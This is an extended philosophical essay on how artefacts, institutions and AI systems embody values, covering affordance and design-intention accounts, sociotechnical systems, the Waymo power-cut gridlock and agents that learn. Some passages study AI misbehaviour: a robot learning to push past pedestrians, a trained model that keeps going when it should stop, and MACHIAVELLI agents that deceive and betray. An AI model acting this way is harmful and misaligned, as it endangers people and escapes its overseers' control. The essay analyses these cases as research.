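Pitt raised a similar worry with his triviality objection, which Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, call "the too many values argument". Pitt was thinking of an artefact's makers and admirers, and van de Poel of its possible uses, but in both cases the danger is that if every artefact embodies a great many values, saying that a particular artefact embodies safety tells us little.

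Klenk anticipated the problem with the help of a 2008 film, *The Horribly Slow Murderer with the Extremely Inefficient Weapon*, in which a killer takes many years to murder someone with a spoon. Klenk accepts that spoons afford killing. To avoid putting them on a level with assault rifles, he proposes to judge an artefact by what it affords to normal people in normal circumstances, and he suggests three questions:

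- How many people will have the ability, given the artefact?
- How likely are they to succeed in normal circumstances, if they try?
- How normal are the circumstances in which this happens?

The spoon does so badly on the second question that it has little or no negative value. Klenk says an AK-47 in outer space would keep its affordance but plausibly lose its value, because empty space is not a relevant setting for judging rifles.

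The bread knife is a harder case than the spoon. Most adults could kill with one, an attacker would have a fair chance of succeeding, and the setting required, a kitchen with two people in it, is common. Few people want to kill anyone, but that doesn't reduce the knife's disvalue, because the second question is about someone who is already trying to. By Klenk's questions, the bread knife therefore has a good deal of the disvalue of killing, even if less than the AK-47.

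Klenk might answer that normal people use bread knives to cut bread. Whether this works depends on what "normal" means. If it means usual, the test gives the wrong result for nuclear weapons. They usually sit in silos and submarines, and nobody has used one in war since 1945, but their power to destroy a city surely matters most in judging them. If "normal" refers to what an artefact is for, the test gives the right result for both bread knives and nuclear weapons. But then we need to know where an artefact's purpose comes from, and the designers' intentions are an obvious source. Klenk admits that there is little hope of defining normality without value judgements, and hopes that a tacit understanding, relative to people's practical interests, will be enough.

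Klenk could also accept that bread knives embody some disvalue. Airport security practice lends this view some support, since staff confiscate bread knives whatever the manufacturer intended, because a knife's ability to kill matters more in an aircraft cabin than its ability to slice bread. Klenk's definition already refers to particular people and conditions, so under it the same knife could embody different values in the cabin and in the kitchen. The drawback is that nobody could say which values the knife embodies without saying where it is.

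*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) suggests a test that mentions neither normality nor intention. Under this test, critics of neutrality have to show that a technology's design, in itself, gives good reason to expect its effects to align with a value, and that this is highly likely when people use the technology. A bread knife would not embody a harmful value, because its design gives us no reason to expect a killing. But the same may be true of a nuclear weapon that a government keeps as a deterrent, since its use is unlikely too. A test based on likelihood would have to account for how bad the outcome would be.

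### Meaningful affordances and their force

Tollon accepts Klenk's general approach but thinks it needs to distinguish between affordances. A glass of water affords drinking whether or not anyone is thirsty, but it draws only the thirsty person to drink. He therefore revises Klenk's approach in two ways.

The first is to separate meaningful affordances from mere possibilities for action. A meaningful affordance connects with a person's concerns, such as her values, memories and long-term goals. Tollon borrows this idea from the philosopher Roy Dings. The same path is a way out of the forest to one walker and the way home to another. A cardboard box in the street affords picking up, and at a higher level it also affords recycling, which is the reason for picking it up.

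Tollon's second revision grades affordances by their force, meaning how strongly they invite or demand an action. He connects this with research on nudges, which influence people by changing how a choice is presented rather than their economic incentives. When British employers began to enrol workers in pension plans unless they opted out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by 37%, according to the figures he cites. Workers could join or stay out under either system, but automatic enrolment made joining the choice that took no effort.

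Force accounts for the bread knife better than normality does, because a bread knife on a kitchen counter draws almost nobody towards killing. Force also helps explain how software can steer people even though they are free to ignore it.

However, the pull of an affordance varies from person to person. Miller's army rifle felt to him like a heavy broomstick, while Geoffrey Canada's gun made him feel like a superhero. Tollon answers that what an object affords stays the same and only its pull depends on the person. But if the pull helps to determine the value, the same gun will have a different value for each person who holds it, unless those values can somehow be combined. An object with a weak pull can also be very dangerous. Pressing a launch button would kill millions of people, and that matters even if nobody is tempted to press it.

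Tollon's own example relies on designers' intentions, which shouldn't matter on an affordance account. He says that an AK-47 invites lethal force more strongly than a small handgun does because its designers made it to be as lethal as possible, whereas the handgun may be meant only for self-defence. He could appeal instead to the rifle's rate of fire and range, but these show how well it kills, not how strongly it invites anyone to kill.

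### The recommender system

Van de Poel raises the most difficult case for his own account. A recommender system is software that chooses what to show each user, such as videos or news articles. Suppose its designers want to serve their customers, but the software systematically contributes to filter bubbles, where people see only what suits their existing tastes, and echo chambers, where they mostly hear their own opinions repeated. Van de Poel associates these effects with the disvalues of disrespect and untruth. On his account, the system does not embody these disvalues because nobody designed it for them. He acknowledges that this conclusion may look mistaken.

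Van de Poel keeps the intention condition. Winner once wrote that unintended consequences are usually "not *not* intended", meaning that nobody took the trouble to rule them out. Van de Poel argues that when harm occurs systematically, not intending it is eventually no longer enough, and designers acquire a duty to redesign the system for the opposite, positive value. Until they do, he would say that the system "fails to embody" certain positive values, not that it embodies disvalues.

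Welcome side effects can become embedded values through intentional design. If designers discover that their recommender helps small publishers find readers, they can adopt this as an aim and design later versions to preserve it. Designers who discover a harmful side effect will rarely adopt it as an aim, so unintended harm tends to remain unembedded.

"Fails to embody" is too weak a description of the recommender, because a toaster also fails to embody truthfulness and no one objects to that. Van de Poel can say that the recommender's designers have a duty that toaster makers don't have, but that criticizes the designers, whereas embedded value was supposed to concern the technology itself.

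Two systems could both be designed without truth in mind, one picking articles at random and the other steadily steering people towards false ones. Neither would embody truthfulness, but users would have much more reason to avoid the second. That reason comes from how the system works, not from its makers' motives or from an unlucky accident. By van de Poel's own standard, this is the right kind of reason for saying that the second system embodies a disvalue.

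Van de Poel's verdict is even less credible if the company knows what is happening. Suppose its managers study the echo chambers, confirm that the system contributes to them, and leave it unchanged because people now spend more time on the site. They foresee the harm but still don't aim at it. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found in 2003 that people tend to call a foreseen side effect intentional if it is harmful, but not if it is helpful. Van de Poel could follow this usage and count harms as part of the design if designers knowingly accept them. That would cover the company after its study but not in the years before, when the system affected its users in the same way.

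Perhaps values and disvalues need different conditions. It seems reasonable to withhold credit from a manufacturer whose kettle is safer only because the company was saving metal, but less reasonable to excuse a product because its defects were accidental. Product liability law in many countries similarly requires an injured customer to show that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer meant any harm.

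Heyndels also holds that artefacts can embody disvalues that nobody intended. His examples include cars and smartphones that harm women because engineers designed them around men. He says that such products go against fairness because they contribute to social inequality, and that their designers may be to blame if they should have known. But almost any object contributes to almost anything. A water bottle on a desk contributes slightly to its owner's family, sports club and employer, and even to the global economy. Heyndels therefore concentrates on contributions to harmful social structures.

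Proper use could provide a more general limit: an artefact would embody a disvalue if its proper use systematically brings that disvalue about, whether or not anyone intended it. The recommender would then embody untruth, because it feeds echo chambers when people use it exactly as its makers suggest. The bread knife would not embody killing, because following its use plan produces only sliced bread. Cars would embody pollution, and an assault rifle would still embody killing if its use plan includes shooting people. Designers' intentions would still matter, because they help to determine what counts as proper use. The proposal would need a threshold for how serious and how regular the harm must be, because otherwise even trivial by-products, such as sawdust from a saw, would count as embodied disvalues.

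### Whether the two accounts are compatible

At the end of his paper, Klenk concedes that his account is compatible with the intentional one, because affordances might give artefacts value even if design intentions do so too. He is right about the 2014 version of the intentional account. A dike that engineers designed for safety, and that provides it, also enables people to live safely behind it, so it can count as embodying safety on both accounts. But he is not right about the 2020 version. If intention is necessary, the recommender cannot embody a disvalue that its designers never intended, whereas on Klenk's account it can.

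Later writers have mostly not insisted on a single account. In 2024, van de Poel himself mentioned both use plans and affordances as explanations of why embedded values are more likely to be realized in use. Costa and Andrade hold that artefacts can be good or bad regardless of their users' intentions. They defend value sensitive design against Pitt but don't commit themselves to one version of it, since making cars and making medicines may call for different versions. *The Ethics of Generative AI* uses affordances to explain how technologies influence what people notice and do, without attributing intentions or moral beliefs to the technologies. Such influence is enough to make a technology morally significant, whether or not the technology embodies a value.

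Part of the disagreement is about words. Van de Poel reserves "embodied" for values that designers have successfully built in, and Klenk uses it for any good or bad thing that an artefact enables. But the choice of definition can also affect what a team checks. A team that checks only whether its recommender serves the intended values could approve the system without looking for echo chambers. To find them, the team would also have to ask what else the system regularly does when people use it as intended.

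## 2020: from single artefacts to whole systems

A system's regular behaviour depends on more than its software. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) gives the example of an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Some measures of algorithmic fairness conflict, so the agency has to decide which kind of unfairness matters most. Even if the algorithm meets the chosen measure, the agency may still treat people unfairly. That depends largely on whether civil servants may depart from the algorithm's advice, whether the agency cares more about finding fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal to someone independent.

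The 2014 account concerned technical artefacts, such as dikes and knives. With its help, one can ask whether the algorithm embodies fairness, but not whether the agency's whole way of detecting fraud does. Van de Poel had a practical reason to close this gap. In 2019, an EU expert group listed four principles for AI: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The engineering association IEEE published a similar list. He wanted a way to assess whether AI systems live up to such principles, and he set three requirements for an account of their values:

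- It should connect values to the design of AI systems, because the ethical codes are largely about design.
- It should treat AI systems as sociotechnical systems, which need hardware, people and social rules to work, and allow for the ways in which AI differs from older technology.
- It should keep humans and AI apart, and not treat AI systems as moral agents similar to people.

The 2014 account already linked values to design and did not rely on artefacts having moral agency, so only the requirement about sociotechnical systems needed new work. Van de Poel distinguishes humans from AI partly for a moral reason. Designers who want to respect human autonomy must be able to distinguish it from the "autonomy" of a machine that runs without supervision. This is a good reason to distinguish the two, but it doesn't prove that an AI system could never be a moral agent, because people can respect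 one another's autonomy while regarding one another as agents.

### The five building blocks

People need to know what belongs to a system before they can judge it. In *Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems*, Kroes, Franssen and colleagues (2004) proposed that a system includes anything that it needs to perform its function and that people can design. A tyre on an aeroplane's landing gear works without an operator, but the aeroplane needs a pilot, and civil aviation also needs air-traffic controllers, pilot licences, insurance and laws. Without the people and rules, it would be hard to say why a runway and a booking system belong to the same system.

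Sociotechnical systems such as civil aviation have three kinds of building block: technical artefacts, human agents and institutions, meaning social rules, not organizations. For AI systems, Van de Poel adds two more, artificial agents and technical norms.

| Building block | What it is | Example at a road junction |
|---|---|---|
| Technical artefacts | Physical objects made to fulfil a practical function | Traffic signals |
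| Human agents | People who use, operate or design parts of the system | Drivers, pedestrians, police officers |
| Institutions | Formal or informal social rules | The law that drivers must stop at a red light |
| Artificial agents | Designed computer or robot systems that are autonomous, interactive and adaptive | Self-driving cars |
| Technical norms | Rules encoded in the system that regulate its artificial agents | The instruction in the car's software to stop at a red light |

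Artificial agents can take over some of the work of human agents, and technical norms do for artificial agents what institutions do for people. Van de Poel thinks technical norms and institutions differ in how they work. We explain why a driver stops at a red light by referring to her intentions and what she knows other people expect of her, but we ultimately explain why a self-driving car stops by referring to physical causes. He acknowledges that this view is controversial, citing the philosophers John Searle in support and Daniel Dennett against.

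Van de Poel holds that an artificial agent can have embedded values because people design it, but can't embed values in anything else because it has no intentions. Machines also can't fill every human role. Kroes and colleagues point out that an autopilot can replace a pilot, but it would be absurd to replace the passengers with "auto-passengers".

### Values in institutions

Van de Poel applies the 2014 formula to institutions almost unchanged. An institution embodies a value if it is conducive to that value because people designed it for that value. It is conducive to the value if the value is achieved or respected when everyone concerned follows the institution in appropriate conditions.

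To say what an institution consists of, he uses a scheme that the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom published in 1995 in *A Grammar of Institutions*. They break an institution down into up to five elements, whose initials spell ADICO:

- **Attributes:** whom it applies to.
- **Deontic:** whether they may, must or must not do something.
- **Aim:** the action or result in question.
- **Conditions:** when, where and how it applies.
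- **Or else:** the penalty for not complying.

A *rule* has all five elements, a *norm* lacks the penalty, and a *shared strategy* also lacks the "may", "must" or "must not". Van de Poel gives an example of each:

| Type | Attributes | Deontic | Aim | Conditions | Or else | Embedded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Car drivers | must | drive on the right | in the Netherlands | the police will fine them | Traffic safety |
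| Norm | Residents | must | greet their neighbours | in this neighbourhood | – | Politeness |
| Shared strategy | Pedestrians | – | walk on the right of the pavement | in busy city centres | – | Convenience |

The three types also differ in why people comply. Pedestrians keep to the right because they expect others to do so and don't want to bump into them. Residents greet their neighbours because they think it is right or know that others expect it. Drivers also want to avoid a fine.

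A norm becomes a rule only when it carries a genuine "or else", for which Ostrom (2005) sets three tests. A group must have decided on the penalty collectively, another rule or norm must authorize someone to impose it, and someone must have the job of watching for violations. Her example of a norm is a notice on a shared microwave telling users to clean up their own mess. Adding "or else!" would make the notice a rule only if the office had also agreed on a penalty and assigned someone to check the microwave.

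An institution can embody a value but fail to realize it because too few people follow the institution's rules. Van de Poel mentions "empty institutions", which exist on paper but have little or no effect on what people do. If a town bans cars from the street outside a school and parents drive there anyway, the ban may still embody safety.

Ostrom discusses two speed limits that are identical except that one carries a small fine and the other the death penalty. She considers them very different rules. Oddly, they seem to embody traffic safety equally on van de Poel's definition, because we are to imagine that everyone obeys, so nobody is punished. The penalty can affect how much safety the rule realizes, but not whether safety is embedded in it.

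Imagining that everyone complies also hides how well a rule works when only some people do. A neighbourhood is still fairly polite if a tenth of its residents never greet anyone, but the roads would be deadly if a tenth of drivers drove on the wrong side. Lawmakers who want to realize safety, and not just embed it, need to know how quickly the benefit shrinks as compliance falls.

The other condition is that somebody designed the institution for the value. Lawmakers did this with the driving rule, but it's less clear who designed the custom of greeting neighbours. Van de Poel answers that people typically create such norms, "either implicitly or explicitly", to serve politeness, and he puts "designed" in quotation marks. In a later paper, Kudina and van de Poel write that institutions typically emerge from past interactions and that people can deliberately design them only "to some extent".

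Suppose the custom began because villagers wanted to find out who was passing through. Politeness would then be an unexpected benefit, and van de Poel says an institution does not embody a value it serves only unexpectedly. One could still defend his verdict by asking why people keep the custom going. Parents who now teach their children to greet the neighbours because it is polite have adopted politeness as the custom's purpose, much as users redesign an artefact when they pass on a new plan for using it.

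This reply is less convincing in the pavement example. A pedestrian who steps to the right wants to avoid a collision and may have no view about how people in general should walk. If adjusting one's own behaviour counts as designing an institution, almost every habit that suits the people who have it meets the design condition.

### People and their values

Van de Poel thinks it is a category mistake to say that people embody values, because embedded values result from design and nobody designs people. People have values, form new ones and instil them in others. Driving instructors do try to make learners careful, but Kroes and colleagues say that such training at most "redesigns" people, in a loose sense, and a trained driver can still think about what she learned and reject it.

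This independence is both a risk and a benefit for the designers of a system. An operator may ignore the instructions and cause an accident, but she may also keep the system working when something happens that the instructions don't cover, as a police officer does by waving cars through when a signal is stuck on red.

What a person does with an artefact depends on her own values and on those embedded in the artefact and the relevant institutions. For example, a driver who is late for work cares about being on time as she approaches a signal turning from green to amber, while the signal and the traffic law both embody safety. An artefact can influence the outcome by affecting what a person decides or through its physical effects, as when a speed bump jolts a driver who doesn't care about its purpose.

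The realized value may differ from all the values that went into the action. If the late driver decides to respect the law and brakes hard, the car behind may hit hers, endangering her and making her even later. Van de Poel doesn't say how to weigh the values against each other, so his analysis is more useful for tracing what contributed to an outcome than for predicting it. He adds that people also judge the outcome, and may respond by changing their behaviour or trying to change the system. After the collision, the driver might campaign for a longer amber phase.

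### Technical norms

A technical norm can have the same content as a law, such as "stop at a red light", but Van de Poel calls it technical because of how it works. A self-driving car cannot perceive a social rule as such, so programmers must translate it into code. Code can't directly govern people either, but it can influence them through the things it controls, as when a car park's software keeps the barrier down until the driver pays.

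Designers can write technical norms in advance, or build artificial agents that pick up norms from their surroundings or develop them by interacting. In principle, designers can create norms that artificial agents always follow, which no lawmaker can do for people. They may prefer not to, because a car that never crosses a solid white line could wait indefinitely behind a broken-down lorry, and applying the law sensibly requires some interpretation.

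According to van de Poel, a technical norm N embodies a value V if:

1. the human designers of the system designed N for V, and
2. executing N within the system is conducive to V.

Unlike his definitions for artefacts and institutions, this one does not require N to be conducive to V *because* the designers designed it for V. He presents it as an application of the same account, so he probably just left the clause out. Without that clause, a norm designed for safety would embody safety even if it served safety only by coincidence, like the kettle that caused milder scalds because its maker wanted to save metal.

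The words "human designers" also mean that if delivery robots worked out among themselves a way of passing on narrow pavements, the resulting norm would not embody convenience, however well it worked, though pedestrians who arrive at the same habit do create an institution that embodies it. Van de Poel can defend this difference by pointing out that pedestrians have intentions and robots don't, but this defence is only as strong as the claim that the pedestrians intended the shared strategy and not merely their own next step.

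Van de Poel thinks researchers have concentrated too much on building ethics into artificial agents and too little on the norms that regulate them. More recent work addresses both. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) distinguishes a micro level, where the goal is to align an AI system's decisions with what matters to an individual, from a macro level, where it is to establish norms for interactions between many agents.

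### Two definitions for a whole system

Van de Poel first defines embedded value for a system that people have designed in its entirety:

**Whole-system definition:** a system embodies V if it is conducive to V because people designed the system for V.

A system is conducive to a value V if V results when its human and artificial agents follow the relevant institutions and technical norms. The institutions include the use plans for the system's artefacts.

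Few sociotechnical systems meet this definition, because most of them develop gradually out of older ones. Kroes and colleagues had already explained why nobody is in full control of their design. The people involved in an airport have different ideas of what it is for, and usually none of them can impose an idea on all the others. Many of them also keep changing the system from within while they work in it. Van de Poel therefore offers a weaker definition:

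**Component definition:** a system embodies V if it is conducive to V because of those components that people designed for V.

Suppose a single team plans a road junction in a new town and chooses the layout, signals, road markings and speed limit to make it safe. If traffic is safe when everyone follows the rules, the junction embodies safety under both definitions.

Suppose a junction in an old town grew up where two cart tracks crossed. The council later installed signals to prevent accidents, and national law requires drivers to stop at a red light. Nobody designed the junction as a whole for safety, so it fails the whole-system definition. But it meets the component definition if the signals and the law make it safe when people obey the signals.

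The word "because" rules out lucky cases here too, such as a junction with faulty signals that is safe only because a landslide has closed one of the roads.

The component definition suits systems that nobody planned. It also means that people who want to embed a value in an existing system may need to redesign only a few of its parts. Van de Poel thinks institutions are often good candidates for redesign, because they regulate how people deal with each other and with artefacts. In AI systems, technical norms may be good candidates for a similar reason.

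Both definitions still make safety rather easy to embed. At an ordinary crossroads, one driver's mistake can kill someone, whereas at a roundabout, where cars are slower and meet at an angle, it is more likely to cause a dent. If everyone follows the rules, both junctions are safe, so neither definition gives us a reason to prefer the roundabout. The same problem arose with the self-driving car whose owner had to react within half a second. It is worse with whole systems, because many more people have to behave perfectly.

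The component definition also doesn't specify how much of the value has to come from the designed parts. If the old junction is quiet mainly because a motorway now takes most of the traffic, the signals may still prevent an accident every few years. As with the weak dike, the account has no threshold for deciding whether that contribution is enough.

### Whether every component must share the value

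In van de Poel's view, what matters is that the value results when everyone follows the AI system's institutions and technical norms. He says explicitly that the designed parts of the system need not all embody the value, and that the people in it need not hold it personally. Pedeferri, however, concludes from van de Poel's paper that an AI system promotes a value if and only if all five of its main components either embody that value or intentionally promote it, which is not van de Poel's view.

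Pedeferri's condition would be far too strict. A driver who stops at red lights only to avoid a fine does not intentionally promote safety, but the junction doesn't lose its embedded safety when he arrives. A street sign that serves only to show people where they are does not make the junction any less safe.

The condition isn't sufficient either, because parts that serve a value separately can fail to serve it together. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo operates self-driving taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and take turns. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a taxi sometimes requests a confirmation check before going on. During the power cut, so many requests came in that a backlog built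 up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

All five building blocks were involved: broken signals, human drivers, the four-way-stop rule, self-driving cars and the encoded version of the rule. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the power cut, but Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams. Carnegie Mellon University self-driving vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the scale of the disruption was concerning.

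Having a single car wait when its software is uncertain is cautious. But when many cars wait at once, they can block streets that ambulances need, and Waymo suspended its service partly to keep its cars out of the way of emergency vehicles. Someone who examined each car and each norm separately could have approved them all and missed this problem.

### Three feedback loops

Van de Poel distinguishes three responses, which he calls feedback loops, for when a system does not bring about the value its designers wanted. The right one depends on which of the designed, embedded and realized values differ.

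| Mismatch | What to change | Example at a junction |
|---|---|---|
| The designed value is embedded, but people's actual use does not realize it | The use | Drivers ignore red lights, so the council runs a campaign to make them stop |
| The designed value is not embedded, so even proper use does not bring it about | The design | The green light is too short for slow walkers, so engineers lengthen it |
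| The system has an effect that nobody intended or foresaw | The designed values | Waiting cars pollute the air outside a school, so the council adds clean air to its aims |

Changing the use is enough only if the design already serves the value. If a pedestrian needs twenty seconds to cross a road and gets only ten, a campaign for careful walking won't help. Revising the designed values is usually only the first step, because someone then has to embed the new value. Van de Poel gives the example of an AI system that unexpectedly discriminates. Its designers may have to add fair treatment to their aims and redesign the system accordingly.

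To tell which response is right, investigators have to find out whether the people involved were following the rules and what the designers were trying to achieve. The realized value alone is not enough, because ten accidents a year look the same in the statistics whether drivers ignored the signals or the signals were badly timed.

It is also harder to separate use from design in a system than in an artefact. If the police start fining drivers who ignore red lights, they change how drivers use the signals without changing the signals themselves. But the fine is an institution, and institutions are parts of the system, so the police have changed the system's design. If drivers simply begin to follow the existing rules, then strictly speaking only the use changes.

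In San Francisco, the passengers had done nothing wrong, so changing the use would not have helped. If Waymo's designers had always wanted the cars to keep traffic moving as well as drive safely, the design had failed to serve one of their values and needed repair. If they had never considered how the checks would affect a whole city, they first had to add keeping traffic moving to their aims. Waymo says that it introduced the checks out of caution when it began operating, that they had worked in smaller power cuts, and that it is now adapting them to its present scale. It sounds as if the company had outgrown its design rather than overlooked a value. Its remedy was to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This reduces the time they spend blocking the road, but Waymo also has to make sure that the cars are still careful enough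 when the signals are out.

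## 2020–2026: AI agents that learn

After the power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's engineers had to change the taxis' software. Some AI systems change their own behaviour while running, without anyone redesigning them. Van de Poel counts such systems as artificial agents, and he thinks they can stop serving a value in a way that dikes and speed bumps cannot.

In 2023, van de Poel described the three properties that set artificial agents apart. They are autonomous because they can change how they operate without human intervention. They are interactive because they pick up signals from their surroundings and act on them. Together, the first two properties make them adaptive, so they can adjust their behaviour to those signals.

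Suppose a company designs a delivery robot to be considerate to pedestrians. At first the robot stops whenever someone is in its way, but it also learns from experience how to deliver faster. It might learn that the pavement outside a school fills up at three o'clock and take another street, which would serve pedestrians better than the original design did. It might also learn that people jump aside if it keeps rolling, and so become less considerate than it was designed to be.

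In the second case, the robot has disembodied a value. By van de Poel's definition, an artificial agent disembodies a value if it once embodied that value and then adapts so that it is no longer conducive to the value under normal circumstances. A crumbling dike also loses its embedded safety, but an inspector can look for cracks. The robot's loss may be harder to detect, because the robot may be in perfect working order and deliver more parcels than ever.

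Learning can remove an embedded value more easily than it can add one. If the robot happens to learn a quieter way of climbing kerbs, it does not embody the value of peace and quiet until the company notices the change and adopts quietness as an aim.

### Moor's four types of ethical agent

The risk of disembodying a value depends partly on how the designers built it in. Van de Poel discusses this using a classification that the philosopher James Moor published in 2006.

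| Moor's type | What it is | Van de Poel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | A system whose behaviour has moral effects | It has no embedded values, because nobody deliberately designed it for those effects |
| Implicit ethical agent | A system that people programmed to behave in line with certain values | It embodies those values if it respects them in proper use, but it may later disembody them |
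| Explicit ethical agent | A system that represents moral categories and reasons about them | It depends on whether designers put the values in or the system picks them up |
| Full ethical agent | A system that also has features such as consciousness, intentions and free will | It is doubtful that anyone can build one |

The considerate robot is an implicit ethical agent. Its designers made it stop for people, but it has no concept of consideration. Van de Poel suggests that designers who want to keep such a value in place should either restrict how the agent can adapt, or monitor it and redesign it when necessary.

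An explicit ethical agent might be safer. If it represents the value, designers may find it easier to stop it from unlearning that value. It may also work out how to respect the value in a situation nobody foresaw, such as a pavement full of people in wheelchairs who cannot jump aside. But this depends on the moral theory the designers give it, and philosophers do not agree on one. Van de Poel also worries that people who leave moral reasoning to machines may weaken their own autonomy and responsibility.

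### Whether training counts as design

For Van de Poel, whether an explicit agent initially embodies values depends on how people build it. If designers work top-down, starting from an ethical theory or a set of values, the agent typically embodies some values from the start. An agent built bottom-up acquires its values from its environment, so Van de Poel concludes that it initially has no embedded values and may learn disvalues as well as values.

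Large language models don't fit neatly into either group. Developers first train them on huge amounts of text, in which people are sometimes honest and sometimes not. They then train the models towards the behaviour they want, for instance with people's ratings of answers or a list of written principles. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* separates implicit methods, which rely on patterns in data, from explicit ones, which express values as something like a formula or a set of logical rules. Training a language model is mostly implicit in this sense. Yet the finished model can discuss honesty at length, which makes it look like one of Moor's explicit agents.

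Developers can arguably design what a model learns, even though no engineer writes the rule that makes it tell the truth. Engineers don't place each crystal in a steel blade either, but we still say they designed the blade to be hard, because they chose a heat treatment for that purpose. Similarly, if developers choose a kind of training because it makes a model honest, and it does, the model seems to meet van de Poel's conditions. The value is missing before the training and embedded afterwards. His conclusion about bottom-up agents therefore holds for those that learn from whatever they happen to encounter, but it is too quick for those whose designers choose the training.

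The link between the two conditions is harder to establish for a trained model than for a blade. Developers train a model for many things at once, including helpfulness, caution and success at difficult tasks, so it may be unclear which aim explains a given behaviour. If training for honesty makes a model refuse most questions, for example, it will tell few lies, but not in the way its developers planned. Comparing versions of the model with and without the honesty training would show whether that training reduced lying, and how.

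Training can also produce behaviour that no one wanted. A model that developers reward for finishing hard tasks may learn to keep going when it should stop. On van de Poel's account, this behaviour is an unintended consequence, like the recommender system's echo chambers, and not an embedded disvalue. That classification is even harder to accept here, because the developers' own training produced the behaviour.

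### Meta-values

Van de Poel (2023) gives three reasons why a technology may have unintended consequences. Its designers may have been careless, they may have lacked knowledge that nobody could reasonably have had, or the outcome may still be open because it depends on future events and choices. Designing for values mainly helps against carelessness. Ignorance and openness are bigger problems for AI systems than for most technologies, because how these systems develop depends on what they encounter.

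Researchers in machine ethics want to solve this by giving AI systems moral capacities, so that the systems keep their own development within bounds. Van de Poel objected in 2023 that artificial moral intelligence was still very far off, partly because we don't fully understand what human moral abilities consist of. He also argued that even a successful moral reasoner would not remove the ignorance or the openness, because adding one makes a system more complex, and complex, tightly connected systems tend to produce more surprises. Language models now discuss moral questions fluently, which weakens the first objection somewhat, but the second applies however capable the reasoner is.

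His alternative is a set of meta-values, which constrain how a system may change instead of what it does on a particular occasion. He proposes at least four:

- **Reversibility:** people can return the system to an earlier state, for example because it regularly stores copies of itself.
- **Adaptability:** people can still intervene and change it.
- **Transparency:** people can find out how it has changed.
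- **Accountability:** someone can explain and answer for the change.

Designers should build these in as hard constraints, such as technical norms, so that the system cannot disembody them. If the delivery robot starts rolling at people, the company can then look up when the behavior began and restore last month's version.

Van de Poel leaves avoiding harm and being fair off his list of values to make permanent, although nobody is likely to want harmful or unfair AI in the future. He argues that what counts as harm or fairness depends more on context and may change, so fixing one interpretation permanently would be a mistake. This is sensible, but the distinction is less sharp than he suggests, because transparency also means different things to an engineer, a court and a customer. Storing old versions of the agent is the easiest of his proposals to make permanent, because the copies can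 sit on a separate computer that the agent cannot reach.

Meta-values don't prevent harm either. Van de Poel asks only that people be able to reverse the system's development, since many consequences of using it are irreversible. For example, restoring an earlier version of a robot doesn't heal a pedestrian whose ankle it broke. He accepts this limit because he regards the introduction of new technology as an experiment whose results no one can fully predict. In his view, designers should leave people some room to intervene, even if this also allows misuse. He makes exceptions for cases like the chain saw, where he thinks a switch that forces users to keep both hands on the machine justifies the loss of freedom.

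### Representing a value and embedding it

Torben Swoboda and Lode Lauwaert are more optimistic about putting morality into the agent itself. Pitt had defended neutrality by arguing that a bridge cannot have values because it doesn't endorse any state of affairs or make decisions. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* replies that an artificial agent does both. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, has a preferred state of affairs, winning, and chooses moves to bring it about. If an agent can rank options by how likely they are to win a game, it can also rank them by how honest or harmful they are.

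Pitt could answer that ranking is not the same as endorsing. AlphaGo's designers chose winning as its goal, and the program has no view about whether winning is worthwhile. The argument against him therefore works only if "endorse" means little more than "select", in which case he loses his reason for saying that technology cannot have values. If it means more, Swoboda and Lauwaert would have to show that artificial agents are closer to people than they themselves want to claim, since they say that such agents need not be full ethical agents.

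Swoboda and Lauwaert also disagree with van de Poel about simple machines. Moor's example of an implicit agent is a cash machine, which behaves honestly in that it shows customers their correct balance and pays out the amount they ask for. Under van de Poel's conditions, the machine can embody honesty if its designers intended it to deal honestly. Swoboda and Lauwaert deny this because the machine has no internal representation of morality. But a cash machine easily passes their own test for refuting neutrality, because its design gives good reason to expect honest service. Requiring an internal representation would also rule out nearly every artefact that van de Poel and Kroes discuss, such as the sea dike, which has no representation of safety.

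Swoboda and Lauwaert cite 2023 experiments by Pan and colleagues to show that designers can put moral values into agents. The experiments used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games in which the player reads about a situation and chooses from a list of actions. In one scene, a masked hunter who has been threatening the player turns to face a rescuer, and the player can shoot the hunter, grab his rifle or kick his legs away. Pan and colleagues labelled the actions and scenes for 13 kinds of wrongdoing, such as killing, stealing, deception and betrayal.

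The first type of agent learned by trial and error to collect as many of a game's achievements as possible. Killing the hunter is one of them, so the agent had a reason to shoot. Pan and colleagues then added an "artificial conscience", a language model they had trained on people's judgements about everyday moral situations. It gave each available action an immorality score, and higher scores caused larger cuts to the reward the agent expected from that action.

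In this example, the conscience's scores come from the paper and the other numbers are made up. Suppose an agent would get 5 points for stealing a book and 4 for putting it back, so it steals the book. The conscience scores stealing at 2 and putting the book back at −1. If we simply subtract these scores from the points, stealing is worth 5 − 2 = 3 and putting the book back is worth 4 + 1 = 5, so the agent puts it back.

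The second type of agent was GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, which received each scene as text and reasoned step by step before choosing. Here Pan and colleagues added an ethical prompt. It told the model to be kind, not to lie, steal or harm others, and not to be greedy or hungry for power. Swoboda and Lauwaert compare each agent only with the same type of agent without the addition:

| Agent | Addition | Kinds of wrongdoing that decreased | Kinds that increased |
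|---|---|---|---|
| Trial-and-error learner | Artificial conscience | 10 of 13 | Deception, betrayal, trespassing |
| GPT-4 | Ethical prompt | 12 of 13 | Deception, marginally |

A third version of GPT-4, with instructions to behave ethically and also to ignore achievements, behaved best overall.

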